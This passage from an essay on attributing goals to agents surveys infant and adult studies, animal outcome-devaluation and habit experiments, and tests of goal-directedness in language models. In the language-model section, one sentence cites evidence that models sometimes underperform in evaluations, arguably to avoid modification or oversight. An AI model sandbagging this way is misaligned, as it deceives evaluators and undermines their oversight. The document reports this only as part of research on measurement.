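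Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 students to treat the shapes as people, then asked them questions. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive, mean, a bully or something similar, and 33 wrote that the disc went into the house to hide or protect itself. Half thought that two men were fighting over a woman, but one student saw a witch chasing children and another saw a mother angry that her children had come home late. The questions exaggerate the agreement, since asking why the triangles fought implies that they did. In the first group, however, everyone except the student who gave a geometrical description had reported the fight and the chase without prompting. Viewers agreed about goals close to the movements, such as catching or escaping, but disagreed about the motives behind them.

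A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two again saw human actions, though their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner whom the disc had come to kill. The shapes and positions were the same, so the order of the movements must have produced much of the original impression.

Heider and Simmel wanted to know which features of the movements led to their students' interpretations, not whether those interpretations were correct. They used words such as "chases" in their own summary of the film because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow. Talk of goals was therefore a useful shorthand for the film, even though the triangle had no goals and someone moved it by hand between exposures.

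### Which toy the hand is reaching for

Infants cannot describe a film, so psychologists measure how long they look at it. The experimenter repeats an event until the infant loses interest, then shows two altered versions. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* explains that researchers treat a longer look at one version as a sign that it conflicts with what the infant had come to expect.

Amanda Woodward used this method in 1998 with infants of six and nine months. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) describes a version in which a person repeatedly reaches for a bear on the left instead of a ball on the right. The toys then swap places, and the person reaches either left for the ball or right for the bear. Infants looked longer when the person reached left for the ball, which suggests that they had understood the earlier reaches as aimed at the bear. Nine-month-olds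 did not respond this way when an arm-sized rod touched the toy instead. This counts against the idea that infants merely link a toy with whatever touches it.

Many laboratories have replicated Woodward's result. But according to Liu (2021), three-month-old infants seem unsure whether a reach is intentional unless they have had some practice at reaching, for example with "sticky mittens" that pick up toys.

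A more demanding test measures where infants look before the hand arrives. In 2012, Cannon and Woodward reported that 11-month-olds looked ahead to the familiar toy in its new place. Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, tried to reproduce this in two laboratories. Their first study tested 144 infants, all 12 months old, in five experiments. The first experiment used a cartoon fish that swam behind a cover on its way to a duck or a ball. Later experiments removed the cover and replaced the fish with a human hand, and the last copied the 2012 procedure as closely as possible. The second study's 104 participants were 11-month-olds, 32-month-olds and adults.

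In all of these experiments, the infants looked ahead to where the agent had gone before rather than to its goal, whether the agent was a fish or a hand. In an earlier experiment with the fish, 9- and 12-month-olds also expected it to keep to its old path, three-year-olds and adults expected it to go to its goal, and two-year-olds showed a mixture of both expectations.

These failures are compatible with the 1998 result, because the two methods measure different things. An infant who could not have predicted that the hand would take the bear may still find it odd when the hand takes the ball. But looking ahead is closer to prediction in the ordinary sense, and on that measure the infants behaved as if the agent had a habit of going left. They may not have been thinking about the agent at all, since they could have developed a habit of looking left after several trials.

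### Efficient paths and the teleological stance

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) tested whether infants expect an agent to change its path when circumstances change. Infants watched a small circle on a screen repeatedly jump over a barrier to reach a larger circle. Once they had lost interest, the barrier disappeared, and the small circle either made the same jump through empty space or went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had already seen it and the straight path was new. Infants who had first watched the circle jump when the barrier was not in its way showed no such difference.

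This study separates a goal from a habit more clearly than the other early infant studies do, because a character that jumped out of habit would jump again, while one trying to reach the larger circle efficiently would take a path that the infant has never seen. *Better Together* later reported a similar result, with 14-month-olds looking for an average of 10.3 seconds when a character chose the harder of two ways to reach the same goal, and for 8.1 seconds when it chose the easier one.

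An infant can expect the circle to take an efficient path without thinking about what the circle believes or wants. Csibra and Gergely illustrated this in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) with the question of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by its result, while "it wanted to be on the other side" explains it by the chicken's mental state. They argued that one-year-olds use only the first kind of explanation, the "teleological stance", which children later extend into an understanding of minds.

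An observer who takes the teleological stance assumes that an agent acts efficiently to reach its goal within the constraints of the situation. The observer can then work out any one of the action, the goal and the constraints from the other two. An observer who knows the goal and sees a barrier can predict that the circle will jump. An observer who sees the circle jump over a barrier towards the larger circle can infer the goal. If a screen hides the ground and the circle jumps on its way to a known goal, the observer can infer that there is an obstacle behind the screen.

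The teleological stance takes all its constraints from the real situation, so it fails when the agent is mistaken about that situation. In a well-known test, a doll called Sally puts a marble in a box and leaves, and another doll moves it to a different box. Children are then asked where Sally will look for the marble. Young children tend to point to where it is now, as they would if they considered Sally's goal and the real situation but not her belief.

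It is less clear whether infants can take beliefs into account in simpler tests. *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* reports an online experiment in which infants watched rabbits open boxes after a toy the rabbits wanted had moved to a new box. When the rabbits knew where the toy was, infants preferred to look at the rabbit that opened the new box, by 58 per cent to 42. When the rabbits wrongly believed the toy was still in the original box, infants preferred to look at the rabbit that opened that one, by 57 per cent to 43. The preferences were small and each group had only about two dozen infants, but the toy's real location cannot explain why the preference reversed.

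### Copying a head touch

In 2002, Gergely and two other psychologists looked for the same kind of reasoning in infants' actions. An earlier experiment had found that two-thirds of 14-month-olds copied an adult who switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead, which was surprising because using a hand is easier. Perhaps the infants noticed that her hands were free and inferred that she had a reason to use her head.

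To test this, the psychologists had the adult pretend to be cold and hold a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, three of the 14 infants who had seen her with her hands occupied touched the lamp with their heads, compared with nine of the 13 who had seen her with her hands free. Infants in both groups also touched the lamp with their hands. The psychologists concluded that infants copy an unusual action when it seems to be the most sensible way to reach the goal.

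The Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* describes a later replication that suggested a simpler explanation. The sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket may have distracted the infants from what she did with her head. When researchers gave infants five minutes to get used to the blanket before the demonstration, about 70 per cent copied the head touch, even though the adult's hands were occupied. If the infants had been reasoning about why she used her head, getting used to the blanket should not have made them more likely to copy her.

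Moritz Daum, who heads the research group, concluded that rational thinking cannot explain selective imitation at this age. The replication removes most of the support from the head-touch experiment, which tested only 27 infants. It does not affect the evidence from the looking-time experiments. An infant can also copy a pointless movement while understanding the goal, and older children often copy steps that are obviously useless.

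### What effort reveals about value

The teleological stance explains why an agent should take the easiest path to its goal, but not which goal it should choose when there are several. For that, an observer needs some idea of how much the agent values each one. The naive utility calculus is a theory of how people estimate this. It proposes that people expect an agent to maximise

U = R − C

where R is the reward of reaching a goal and C is the cost of the actions needed to reach it. If a triangle offers a reward of 5 at a cost of 3, and a square a reward of 1 at a cost of 2, the utilities are 2 and −1, and the agent should go to the triangle. The calculus is "naive" in the sense that it is an everyday theory of other people. It does not say that anyone's brain really subtracts costs from rewards when choosing.

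Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested whether infants could infer how much an agent values a goal from the effort it will make to reach it. A cartoon character jumped a low barrier to reach one companion but refused to jump a medium one. For the other companion, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. If the three barriers take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to jump, the character must value reaching the first companion at between 1 and 2 units and the second at between 2 and 3. The character had accepted and refused each companion equally often, so infants could tell which it preferred only from the heights of the barriers. In the test, both companions were equally easy to reach, and the character repeatedly approached one of them.

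One further experiment replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness, which separated effort from the length and speed of the jump. Another used gaps of different widths, which separated effort from height. Altogether, 80 ten-month-olds took part.

| What made the action costly | Infants | Average looking time when the character chose the less valued companion | When it chose the more valued one |
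|---|---|---|---|
| Height of a barrier | 24 | 28.4 seconds | 21.8 seconds |
| Steepness of a ramp | 24 | 30.9 seconds | 27.1 seconds |
| Width of a gap | 32 | 23.1 seconds | 17.5 seconds |

In each experiment, the infants looked longer when the character chose the companion for which it had made less effort. The individual results are not overwhelming, with p-values between 0.015 and 0.019, and the last two come from one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. The three together are much stronger evidence than any one alone, and Liu and colleagues had registered the third experiment's predictions in advance.

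It is less certain that the infants were thinking about effort. Before the third experiment's main scenes, they saw a ball roll into each gap and shatter, so a wide gap may have looked dangerous as well as tiring. Liu and colleagues left open whether infants weigh risk as they weigh physical work, and *Dangerous Ground* later examined how one-year-olds respond to agents who take dangerous paths. A character that risks more for one companion than for another presumably values that companion more, so the infants' expectation would be sensible whether they were thinking about effort or danger.

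### Inverse planning

Observers can rarely read off a value as neatly as in these cartoons. Inverse planning treats the problem as one of probability:

P(R, C | A) ∝ P(A | R, C) × P(R, C)

The last term is how plausible the observer finds a set of rewards and costs before seeing anything. The middle term, which usually comes from the Boltzmann rule, is how likely an agent with those rewards and costs is to take action A. Multiplying the two gives the observer's updated view, which the observer can use to predict what the agent will do when the costs change. Liu and colleagues compared a model of this kind with simpler ones that considered only costs, only rewards, or surface features of the movements. Only the full model accounted for all their results and for those of several earlier infant studies.

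Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum had already tested inverse planning on adults in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). People watched an agent move through a simple maze with three possible goals and judged partway along which one it was heading for. A model in which the agent could change goals matched their judgements closely. It matched them better than a model in which the goal never changed, because people quickly dropped their first guess when the agent turned away, while the fixed-goal model still counted the earlier steps as evidence against the new goal. It also matched them better than a simple rule based only on the agent's latest movement.

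These results show that people's judgements about goals can be systematic enough for a model to predict. The researchers drew the agents' paths themselves and compared the model with observers' judgements, so the results do not show that the agents plan.

An inverse planning model could predict observers' judgements about an agent well but predict the agent's behaviour badly. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner goes forward until it hits something and then turns right, and this happens to take it towards its charger. People watching may well say at first that it is going to recharge, and the model should predict that they will. If somebody then moves the charger, the model would predict that the robot will head for the new position, but the robot will carry on as before. Agreement between observers doesn't show that their judgement is correct, since they may all be making the same mistake. Many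 admirers of the horse Clever Hans, for example, wrongly believed that he could do arithmetic.

Assuming near-rational planning can mislead observers about people too. For example, they may conclude that someone who keeps failing to save prefers to spend. A psychologist should include this error in a model that predicts what observers will say, but leave it out when predicting how the spender would respond to a bank's offer to lock the savings away.

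### Predicting people from habits, traits and roles

The philosopher Kristin Andrews objects that people often predict each other without considering beliefs and desires. In *Do Apes Read Minds?* (2012), she argues that we also rely on past behaviour, personality traits, stereotypes, social norms and the situation. We expect a waiter to bring the menu because that is what waiters do. We expect a friend who is always late to be late again, even though we know she wants to be on time.

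A defender of the intentional stance could reply that these are shortcuts, and that we return to reasoning about beliefs and desires when something unusual happens. If the restaurant catches fire, we expect the waiter to run, whatever waiters normally do. But even on this view, we rely on the shortcuts for much of our everyday prediction, and in the friend's case the shortcut gives the better prediction.

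Andrews's view also fits some of the laboratory results. The infants in Ganglmayer and colleagues' study looked where the agent had gone before, and Heider and Simmel's students called the large triangle a bully, which is a trait. Most of the other experiments leave little room for predictions based on past behaviour or traits. A circle that has just appeared on a screen has no job, reputation or customs, so an observer can use little besides its movements and the obstacles in its way. These experiments are therefore good evidence that people can reason about goals, but poor evidence of how often they do so in everyday life.

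### Assuming human traits in language models

Language models give observers many of the cues they normally get from people. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human terms for these systems were common and becoming more common. They describe the tendency to use such terms as automatic even among experts, and accept that the terms are often useful.

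De Wynter (2026), in *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II*, argues that researchers often assume what they should be testing. He surveyed 315 papers from mid-2024 to mid-2026, using a language model to help filter them. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft researcher builds a working neural network out of goats*, 57 per cent of the papers assumed that language models have human-like traits, such as morality or understanding, and 36 per cent reached conclusions consistent with that assumption. Only 47 papers took such traits as their subject, and 77 per cent of those concluded that the models had them.

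De Wynter calls it circular to assume a trait and then design an experiment to prove it. The 57 per cent figure does not measure how often this happens, because most of the papers were not trying to establish a trait. By his count, at most 47 of the 315 could have made that mistake. The 36 per cent figure, about 113 papers, may be more worrying. Only about 36 of the papers that studied such traits reached a favourable conclusion, which seems to leave more than 70 that attributed human traits to language models without having set out to investigate them.

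An experiment can start from a hypothesis without being circular, provided that its results could count against that hypothesis. De Wynter recommends reporting only what a model does under stated conditions. Comparing a goal with its rivals requires the same kind of reporting.

He built a tiny neural network inside the strategy game Age of Empires II, with a goat on grass standing for 0 and a goat on a bridge for 1. In principle, one could run a language model this way and get the same answers, but few people would feel that the goats were talking to them. This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that a language model is talking to us, but not a reason to reject attributing goals to it when doing so predicts its answers. Those predictions would work as well for the goats as they did for the chess program in the Game of Life.

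## Experiments that change what an outcome is worth

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may be doing so to get the food, or simply because it has often pressed the lever in that cage. Both explanations predict the same behaviour as long as the rat wants the food. To tell them apart, an experimenter can make the food unwanted after training and then return the rat to the lever, a procedure psychologists call outcome devaluation.

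An optimiser should stop pressing a lever at the first opportunity once it no longer wants the food, because it can work out that pressing leads to the food and that the food is now worthless. A habit should persist, because the lever and cage that trigger it have not changed. Experimenters run the test "in extinction", which means that the lever no longer delivers anything, because otherwise even a habit would fade as the rat kept tasting food it disliked.

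De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that, to pass this test, a rat must know that pressing produces this particular food and must use the food's current value when deciding whether to press. A failure in either could explain why a rat keeps pressing.

### Longer training in rats and mice

In 1981, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food regardless of what they did. The researchers then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for and others an aversion to the free food, all away from the lever. Experimenters often create such an aversion by making animals nauseous after they eat. When the rats could press the lever again, those averse to the food they had worked for pressed significantly less than the others.

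Both groups had developed an aversion to a food they ate during training, so a general loss of appetite should have affected them equally. The difference between them suggests that the rats knew which food the lever produced and took into account whether they still wanted it.

In a second study, published in 1982, Adams had some rats make 100 rewarded presses before the devaluation and others make 500. The first group then pressed less for the unwanted food, but the second pressed as much as rats that still liked theirs. Whether the rats wanted the food therefore predicted their behaviour after moderate training but not after extensive training, although both groups had looked like hungry rats pressing a lever during training.

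Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, found a similar change in 27 mice that pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. Once the mice had learned to press, one group trained for two days on the final reward schedule and the other for seven. Before each test, a mouse could drink as much as it liked of one flavour for 45 minutes. The two-day group pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for than after filling up on the other, while the seven-day group pressed about equally after either.

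When the researchers also suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, the mice with the longer training became sensitive to devaluation again. This suggests that they still knew what the lever produced but had stopped acting on that knowledge.

In the 1980s, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found that even after extensive training, rats stayed sensitive to devaluation if they had been choosing between actions that earned different foods. One explanation is that an animal with a choice keeps noticing what happens when it does not perform each action, and so keeps learning what each action earns.

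A rat may also need to discover that its tastes have changed. In 1991, Bernard Balleine and Dickinson reported that rats made ill after eating sugar worked less for it only if they had tasted it again before the test. Rescorla later questioned whether this second taste is always necessary. If it is, a rat that keeps pressing the lever may be pursuing a food it mistakenly expects to enjoy. Its pressing would then not be a habit, even though it failed the devaluation test.

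### Stored values and planned values

Computer scientists distinguish two ways of learning from rewards, and neuroscientists have used the distinction to explain these results. A model-free learner stores a single value for each action and adjusts it after each attempt:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

Suppose pressing has a stored value of 1.0 and the learning rate is 0.1. One unrewarded press lowers the value to 0.9, and five lower it to 0.59. If the animal instead becomes ill in another room, the value of pressing stays at 1.0, because the animal has not pressed and the stored number does not record which food it came from.

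A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and calculates the action's value when needed. If pressing a lever produces a pellet with probability 1, and the pellet's worth has fallen from 1 to 0, the animal can calculate that pressing is worth 1 × 0 = 0 before it touches the lever.

During a test in extinction, both kinds of learner press less and less, so a decline alone is not evidence of planning. The table shows what happens when an animal has two levers that once produced equally good foods, and one food has become worthless. It assumes the planner lowers its estimate of the chance of food by a tenth after each unrewarded press.

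| Unrewarded presses on each lever | Stored value of either lever | Planned value, unwanted food | Planned value, wanted food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.59 |

Only the planner ever prefers one lever to the other, and it does so from the start. This is why experimenters compare the unwanted food with one the animal still wants.

Planning is more flexible than using stored values, but it takes more calculation. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain relies on whichever method currently gives the less uncertain estimate. After long training on a simple task, a stored value is based on a lot of experience, which could explain why Adams's rats changed between 100 and 500 rewards.

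An agent can also combine habits and goals. Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, designed a simulated robot that navigates by sight. One part of its network computes a habitual "intention" from what the camera shows, and another computes a goal-directed intention that also takes a goal into account. The robot acts on an average of the two, weighting each by one divided by its variance, a measure of uncertainty. If the habitual intention is 0 with a variance of 1, and the goal-directed one is 10 with a variance of 4, the weights are 1 and 0.25 and the average is 2. An observer who knew only the robot's goal or only its habits would predict its movements badly.

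Many researchers use model-free learning as a working definition of habit. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, object that model-free learning depends entirely on rewards, whereas an established habit should not depend on them at all. They tested whether repetition alone could form a habit. The more often people had made a choice during training, the more habitual it was later, and the results suggested that habits can form without any external reward.

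The two accounts predict different things when rewards stop. A stored value falls with each unrewarded press, but a tendency that grows through repetition gets stronger with each press.

### Animals that lose food by working for it

Manusky and colleagues also gave their mice an hour-long test in which pressing was counterproductive. A drink arrived every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the wait. A mouse that never pressed would collect 180 rewards. Mice with the longer training pressed more than the others and earned fewer rewards. They still pressed more the next day, in a ten-minute test without rewards. Unlike the devaluation test, the hour-long session gave the mice time to learn from the consequences of pressing.

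David and Harriet Williams reported a more striking case in 1969. They lit a small disc, or key, for a few seconds before giving a pigeon grain. Pigeons start pecking a key like this without any training. The Williamses then arranged for each peck to turn off the light and cancel the grain. The birds only had to wait to eat, yet many kept pecking and lost much of their food.

Neither kind of learning from rewards explains this. A planner would see that pecking prevents food. A model-free learner would find that it got grain only when it waited, and would gradually stop pecking. A rule that the pigeon brings to the experiment, "peck at whatever signals grain", predicts the behaviour better. In ordinary surroundings, pecking at signs of food usually helps a pigeon to eat, so an observer could easily mistake the rule for an attempt to get as much grain as possible.

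The animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland described similar failures in 1961. They taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" for food. The pigs did this well at first, but over weeks or months they began dropping the coins along the way, rooting at them with their snouts and tossing them in the air. Eventually a pig could take ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and would not earn enough to eat. The Brelands at first suspected that the pigs were not hungry enough. But making them hungrier, which should have made the food worth more, made the rooting stronger.

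The Brelands concluded that trained behaviour drifts towards what a species instinctively does to get food. Their evidence came from animals they had trained commercially, not from a controlled experiment, but they saw this drift in one pig after another. A trainer who knew how pigs forage would have predicted the drift better than one who knew only that the pigs wanted to eat.

### Children and cartoons

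Klossek, Russell and Dickinson (2008) adapted outcome devaluation for young children by using cartoons instead of food. Children saw two pictures on a screen and could touch each one to play clips from a different cartoon series. The experimenters then showed one series repeatedly until the children were bored with it. In the test, the pictures came back, but touching them played nothing.

*Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* describes an experiment with children in three age groups: 16 to 27 months, 27 to 37 months and 37 to 48 months. All three groups learned to play clips from two series by touching pictures, and came to prefer the less familiar series. But only the two older groups touched the picture for their preferred series more often than the other picture.

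The youngest children might have found two pictures and two cartoons too much to keep track of. *Goal directedness and decision making in infants* (Kenward, Folke and colleagues, 2009) used a simpler task with one action, and raised the value of the outcome instead of lowering it. Children learned to press a button to get an object out of a box. The experimenters then made the object more valuable to some of them, and later made it disappear. At 24 months, these children were more likely to press the button than children for whom the object's value had not changed. There was no such difference at 14 and 19 months.

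*Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* concludes from the two experiments that children become truly goal-directed only at about age two. Kenward and colleagues were more cautious. The younger children may not have learned exactly what the button did, may not have come to want the object more, or may have done both without combining them into a decision. Their caution seems right, because only the last would be a failure to act on a goal the child had.

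The ten-month-olds in Liu and colleagues' experiments expected a cartoon character to choose the companion it had worked harder to reach. If we take both sets of results at face value, infants' own choices don't pass a similar test until more than a year after they first expect a character's choices to depend on what it values. This puzzling gap may be partly due to the tests, since looking at a screen demands much less of an infant than remembering and performing an action.

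Other evidence seems to show goals in younger infants, but has a simpler explanation. In one experiment, infants of six and eight months made a picture appear in the middle of a screen by looking at a red disc at the side. They soon began looking at the middle before the picture appeared, as if they had looked at the disc in order to see the picture. But *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* describes a simulated agent that did the same without any representation of a goal. It had learned from rewards to look at the middle after looking at the disc.

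Children, like rats, seem more likely to act on an outcome's current value if they had a choice during training. Psychologists in Cambridge taught 42 three- and four-year-olds to touch two pictures on a screen, each of which earned clips from a different cartoon series. Half of the children chose between the pictures throughout training, and the other half saw one picture at a time. Both groups earned about ten clips from each series. After one series had become boring, the children who had been choosing favoured the picture for the other series, while the rest touched both pictures about equally. The statistical evidence for a difference between the groups was fairly weak (p = 0.044), but the result matches what Colwill and Rescorla found in rats. It also means that a few minutes of training can produce behaviour that looks like a habit, even in children old enough to pursue a goal.

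### The search for habits in adults

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and two colleagues reported that training turned goal-directed actions into habits in people, as it seems to in rats. Adults pressed keys to earn two snacks, either for one day (16 people) or for three (15 people), and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, the people with one day's training pressed less for that snack, but those with three days' training did not.

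De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the same effect in five experiments between 2011 and 2016, and failed each time. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come there, so pressing the pedal for that wrist no longer served a purpose. The students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing it than the others. Extra training also made no difference when the threat was a loud noise, in a task with rewards, or in two attempts to repeat the 2009 experiment.

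These failures are hard to attribute to chance. If the effect were as large as the 2009 study suggested, 16 participants in total would have given an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and de Wit and colleagues aimed for at least 24 in each group. But three of the five experiments used tasks quite unlike the original, so they are weaker evidence against its result.

Two later teams, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also repeated the 2009 experiment and found that longer training made no difference. But most of their participants kept pressing for the snack they had just eaten their fill of, even after one day of training. Both teams concluded that the task creates habits so quickly that further training adds little.

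In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. Nobody had to eat what they earned during the test, so they might have been saving it for later, a goal the experimenter had failed to remove. They might also have thought that earning more would count as doing well, or pressed keys out of boredom.

To make the loss of value clearer, the researchers replaced the snacks with diamonds and gold bars, which both added to the students' pay. They trained 55 students for one day and 52 for three days, then told them in a message that gold would now reduce their pay. Most students then pressed much less for gold but kept pressing for diamonds. This group included 31 of the 55 students trained for one day and 40 of the 52 trained for three, so longer training went with less habit-like behaviour. Most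 of the other 36 students also pressed somewhat less for gold.

Just before the test, the students had also rated how pleasant they found each reward. Those who still rated gold relatively highly tended to adjust less, with a correlation of 0.32. The researchers also reanalysed Pool's and Gera's data and found correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 between how much the snack had lost its appeal and how much people adjusted. These correlations are modest, so failed devaluation probably explains only part of the persistence. Still, the money experiment gives good reason to doubt that most people in the earlier studies had formed habits in a day.

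The difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann described arises here in practice. A person who keeps pressing may be acting regardless of what they want, or the experimenter may be wrong about what they want. Checking what each participant wants helps to separate these explanations. A fall in the group's average liking for a snack does not, because a few people who now find it disgusting can lower the average even though others would happily eat more.

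Adults might still form habits but override them when they have time to think. In *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain*, adults responded on about 10 per cent of trials whose outcome had lost its value. They also made errors on about 7 per cent of trials whose outcome was still valuable, so the difference between the two error rates was only about three percentage points.

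Habits show up more clearly when people have to hurry. In an experiment that several laboratories have since replicated, people practised a response to each of several pictures and then learned new responses to some of them. When they had very little time to prepare, they often gave the old response to these pictures.

In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) combined time pressure with devaluation. Over six days, 29 adults completed 1,440 training trials in a game about a character called Sam, who enjoyed meeting people and being in nature. They then learned that Sam had become bored with one of these and that they should stop responding to the organisations that offered it. On each trial they had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare. Time pressure did not reveal habits in this test.

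One possible reason is that people only have to withhold a response after devaluation, whereas in the other test they must replace one response with another. Nebe and colleagues compared six laboratory measures of habit and found no evidence that they captured the same thing, or that any of them matched the habits people reported in everyday life. "Habit" may therefore cover several tendencies that need to be predicted separately.

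It may also be difficult to create habits in a laboratory within a few days. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports success with an app that people opened repeatedly each day to collect gold. On the third or tenth day, a message told them that their warehouse could not store any more gold until it was emptied. The researchers then counted how often people kept opening the app. Opening an app over several days is closer than an hour of pressing keys to how people come to check their phones for no particular reason, so it may suit the study of habits better.

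### Changing the stakes for a language model

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate how hard a language model works at an assigned task from how able it is. They define goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

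In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, but each measurement contained a random error, so it helped to measure every block several times. Suppose that towers built from two random blocks average 15 cm, and that the model measures well enough that its towers could average 17 cm. If its towers actually average 16 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5.

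Everitt and colleagues had the model estimate the height of one block in a separate task, and recorded its errors, to find out how well it could do. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size but always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. A model that measures badly can therefore get the full score of 1 without building the best tower.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The tasks also included dividing blocks into two towers of similar height. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

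Much more capable models have since replaced all eight, so these scores are weak evidence about current systems. But the models ranked in roughly the same order on each task, and in a similar order when Everitt and colleagues tested how readily they rebuilt a fallen tower. A model's score on one task therefore gave some indication of how it would do on another, although all the tasks involved blocks.

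The meaning of a low score is less clear. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which could conflict with measuring a block ten times. A low score might then reflect a competing goal, or just a habit of finishing early. The method also assumes that models perform as well as they can on the smaller tasks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites evidence that models sometimes underperform in evaluations, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. A model that underperformed when estimating heights would seem less able than it was, and so more goal-directed.

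Everitt and colleagues also changed how much the task seemed to matter by telling Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". The first message improved its towers and the second made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model still did far worse than its measured abilities allowed.

The discouraging message resembles devaluation, but it did not make one outcome worthless while leaving another valuable, and the model had not first learned an action by earning that outcome. Reduced effort also wouldn't show that the model wanted tall towers. A system that wanted them might try less hard on hearing that they didn't matter, but so might one that imitates how people write when they have lost interest, or one whose persona takes "why bother" as permission to do less. Everitt and colleagues mention devaluation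 among the tests of goal-directedness in people, but did not think existing tests could be applied directly to language models, because most run in real time and many use sounds or images.

A closer counterpart would need a training stage. Researchers could reward a model for using one software tool to collect gold and another to collect diamonds, with gold and diamonds equally valuable, and train some copies of the model much more than others. In a new conversation, they would then mention that gold now costs more to store than it sells for. They would not tell the model to avoid the gold tool, since obeying would only show that it follows instructions. The tools would return no results during the test, and the researchers would compare how often the copies used each one.

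They would also need to check that the model had understood the news, perhaps by offering it a direct choice between gold and diamonds. If it chose diamonds but kept using the gold tool, it would be behaving like Adams's rats after 500 rewards. If it switched tools at once, it would have passed the test, as his other rats did after 100 rewards. Switching would not show whether the model wanted valuable goods for their own sake or was working out what its user would want.

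## Experiments that change the situation or make a step useless

Outcome devaluation changes how much a reward is worth but not how to get it. Experimenters can also keep the reward's value the same and change how to get it. Suppose two people walk to work along the river every day, one because it is the quickest route and the other out of habit. When the path floods, the first should go through the town, while the second may well walk to the water's edge before thinking about the flood.

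When an agent reaches the same end by new means, this supports attributing an objective to it, because the objective predicts a movement the agent has not made before. The prediction could also easily have been wrong, since most of the agent's other options would not reach that end.

Experimenters can also make one step of a familiar sequence useless and see whether the agent drops it. An optimiser should drop a step that takes time or effort and achieves nothing, so repeating it counts against treating the agent as an optimiser. But the agent may not know the step is useless, or the step may serve a purpose the experimenter overlooked. Either explanation can be correct, but experimenters can also invent one afterwards to save a failed prediction.

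### Rats in a plus-shaped maze

A plus maze has four arms that meet in the middle. Suppose a rat always starts at the end of the north arm and always finds food at the end of the west arm, which is a right turn from the middle. The rat may have learned where the food is, which psychologists call place learning, or it may have learned to turn right, which they call response learning. If the experimenter starts it from the south arm instead, a rat that learned the place will turn left towards the food's location, while a rat that learned the response will turn right into the empty east arm.

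*Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes the dispute that produced this maze. Edward Tolman thought that rats learn the layout of their surroundings and act on what they expect to find, while Clark Hull thought that they learn links between stimuli and movements. Hull advised psychologists to imagine an animal as a robot so that they wouldn't credit it with purposes. In the 1940s, Tolman's laboratory found that rats learned faster when the food stayed in one place than when the same turn always led to it. Another laboratory soon reported the opposite result.

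The rooms were part of the reason, since rats tend to learn places in rooms full of landmarks and turns in bare ones. By the end of the 1950s, most psychologists had stopped asking which kind of learning was natural to rats, because the answer depended so much on the conditions.

The amount of training matters too. Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*, gave rats four trials a day from the same starting arm of a maze, and tested them from the opposite arm on days 8 and 16. On day 8 the rats went to where the food had been. On day 16 they made their usual turn, which took them away from it. As with Adams's lever-pressing rats, the goal no longer predicted their behaviour after longer training.

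The rats still had the older knowledge on day 16. When Packard and McGaugh used a local anaesthetic to silence the dorsolateral striatum, the region that Manusky and colleagues suppressed in their mice, the rats went to the correct place on day 16 as well as on day 8. When they silenced the hippocampus, which is important for spatial memory, the rats showed no preference on day 8 and repeated the turn on day 16.

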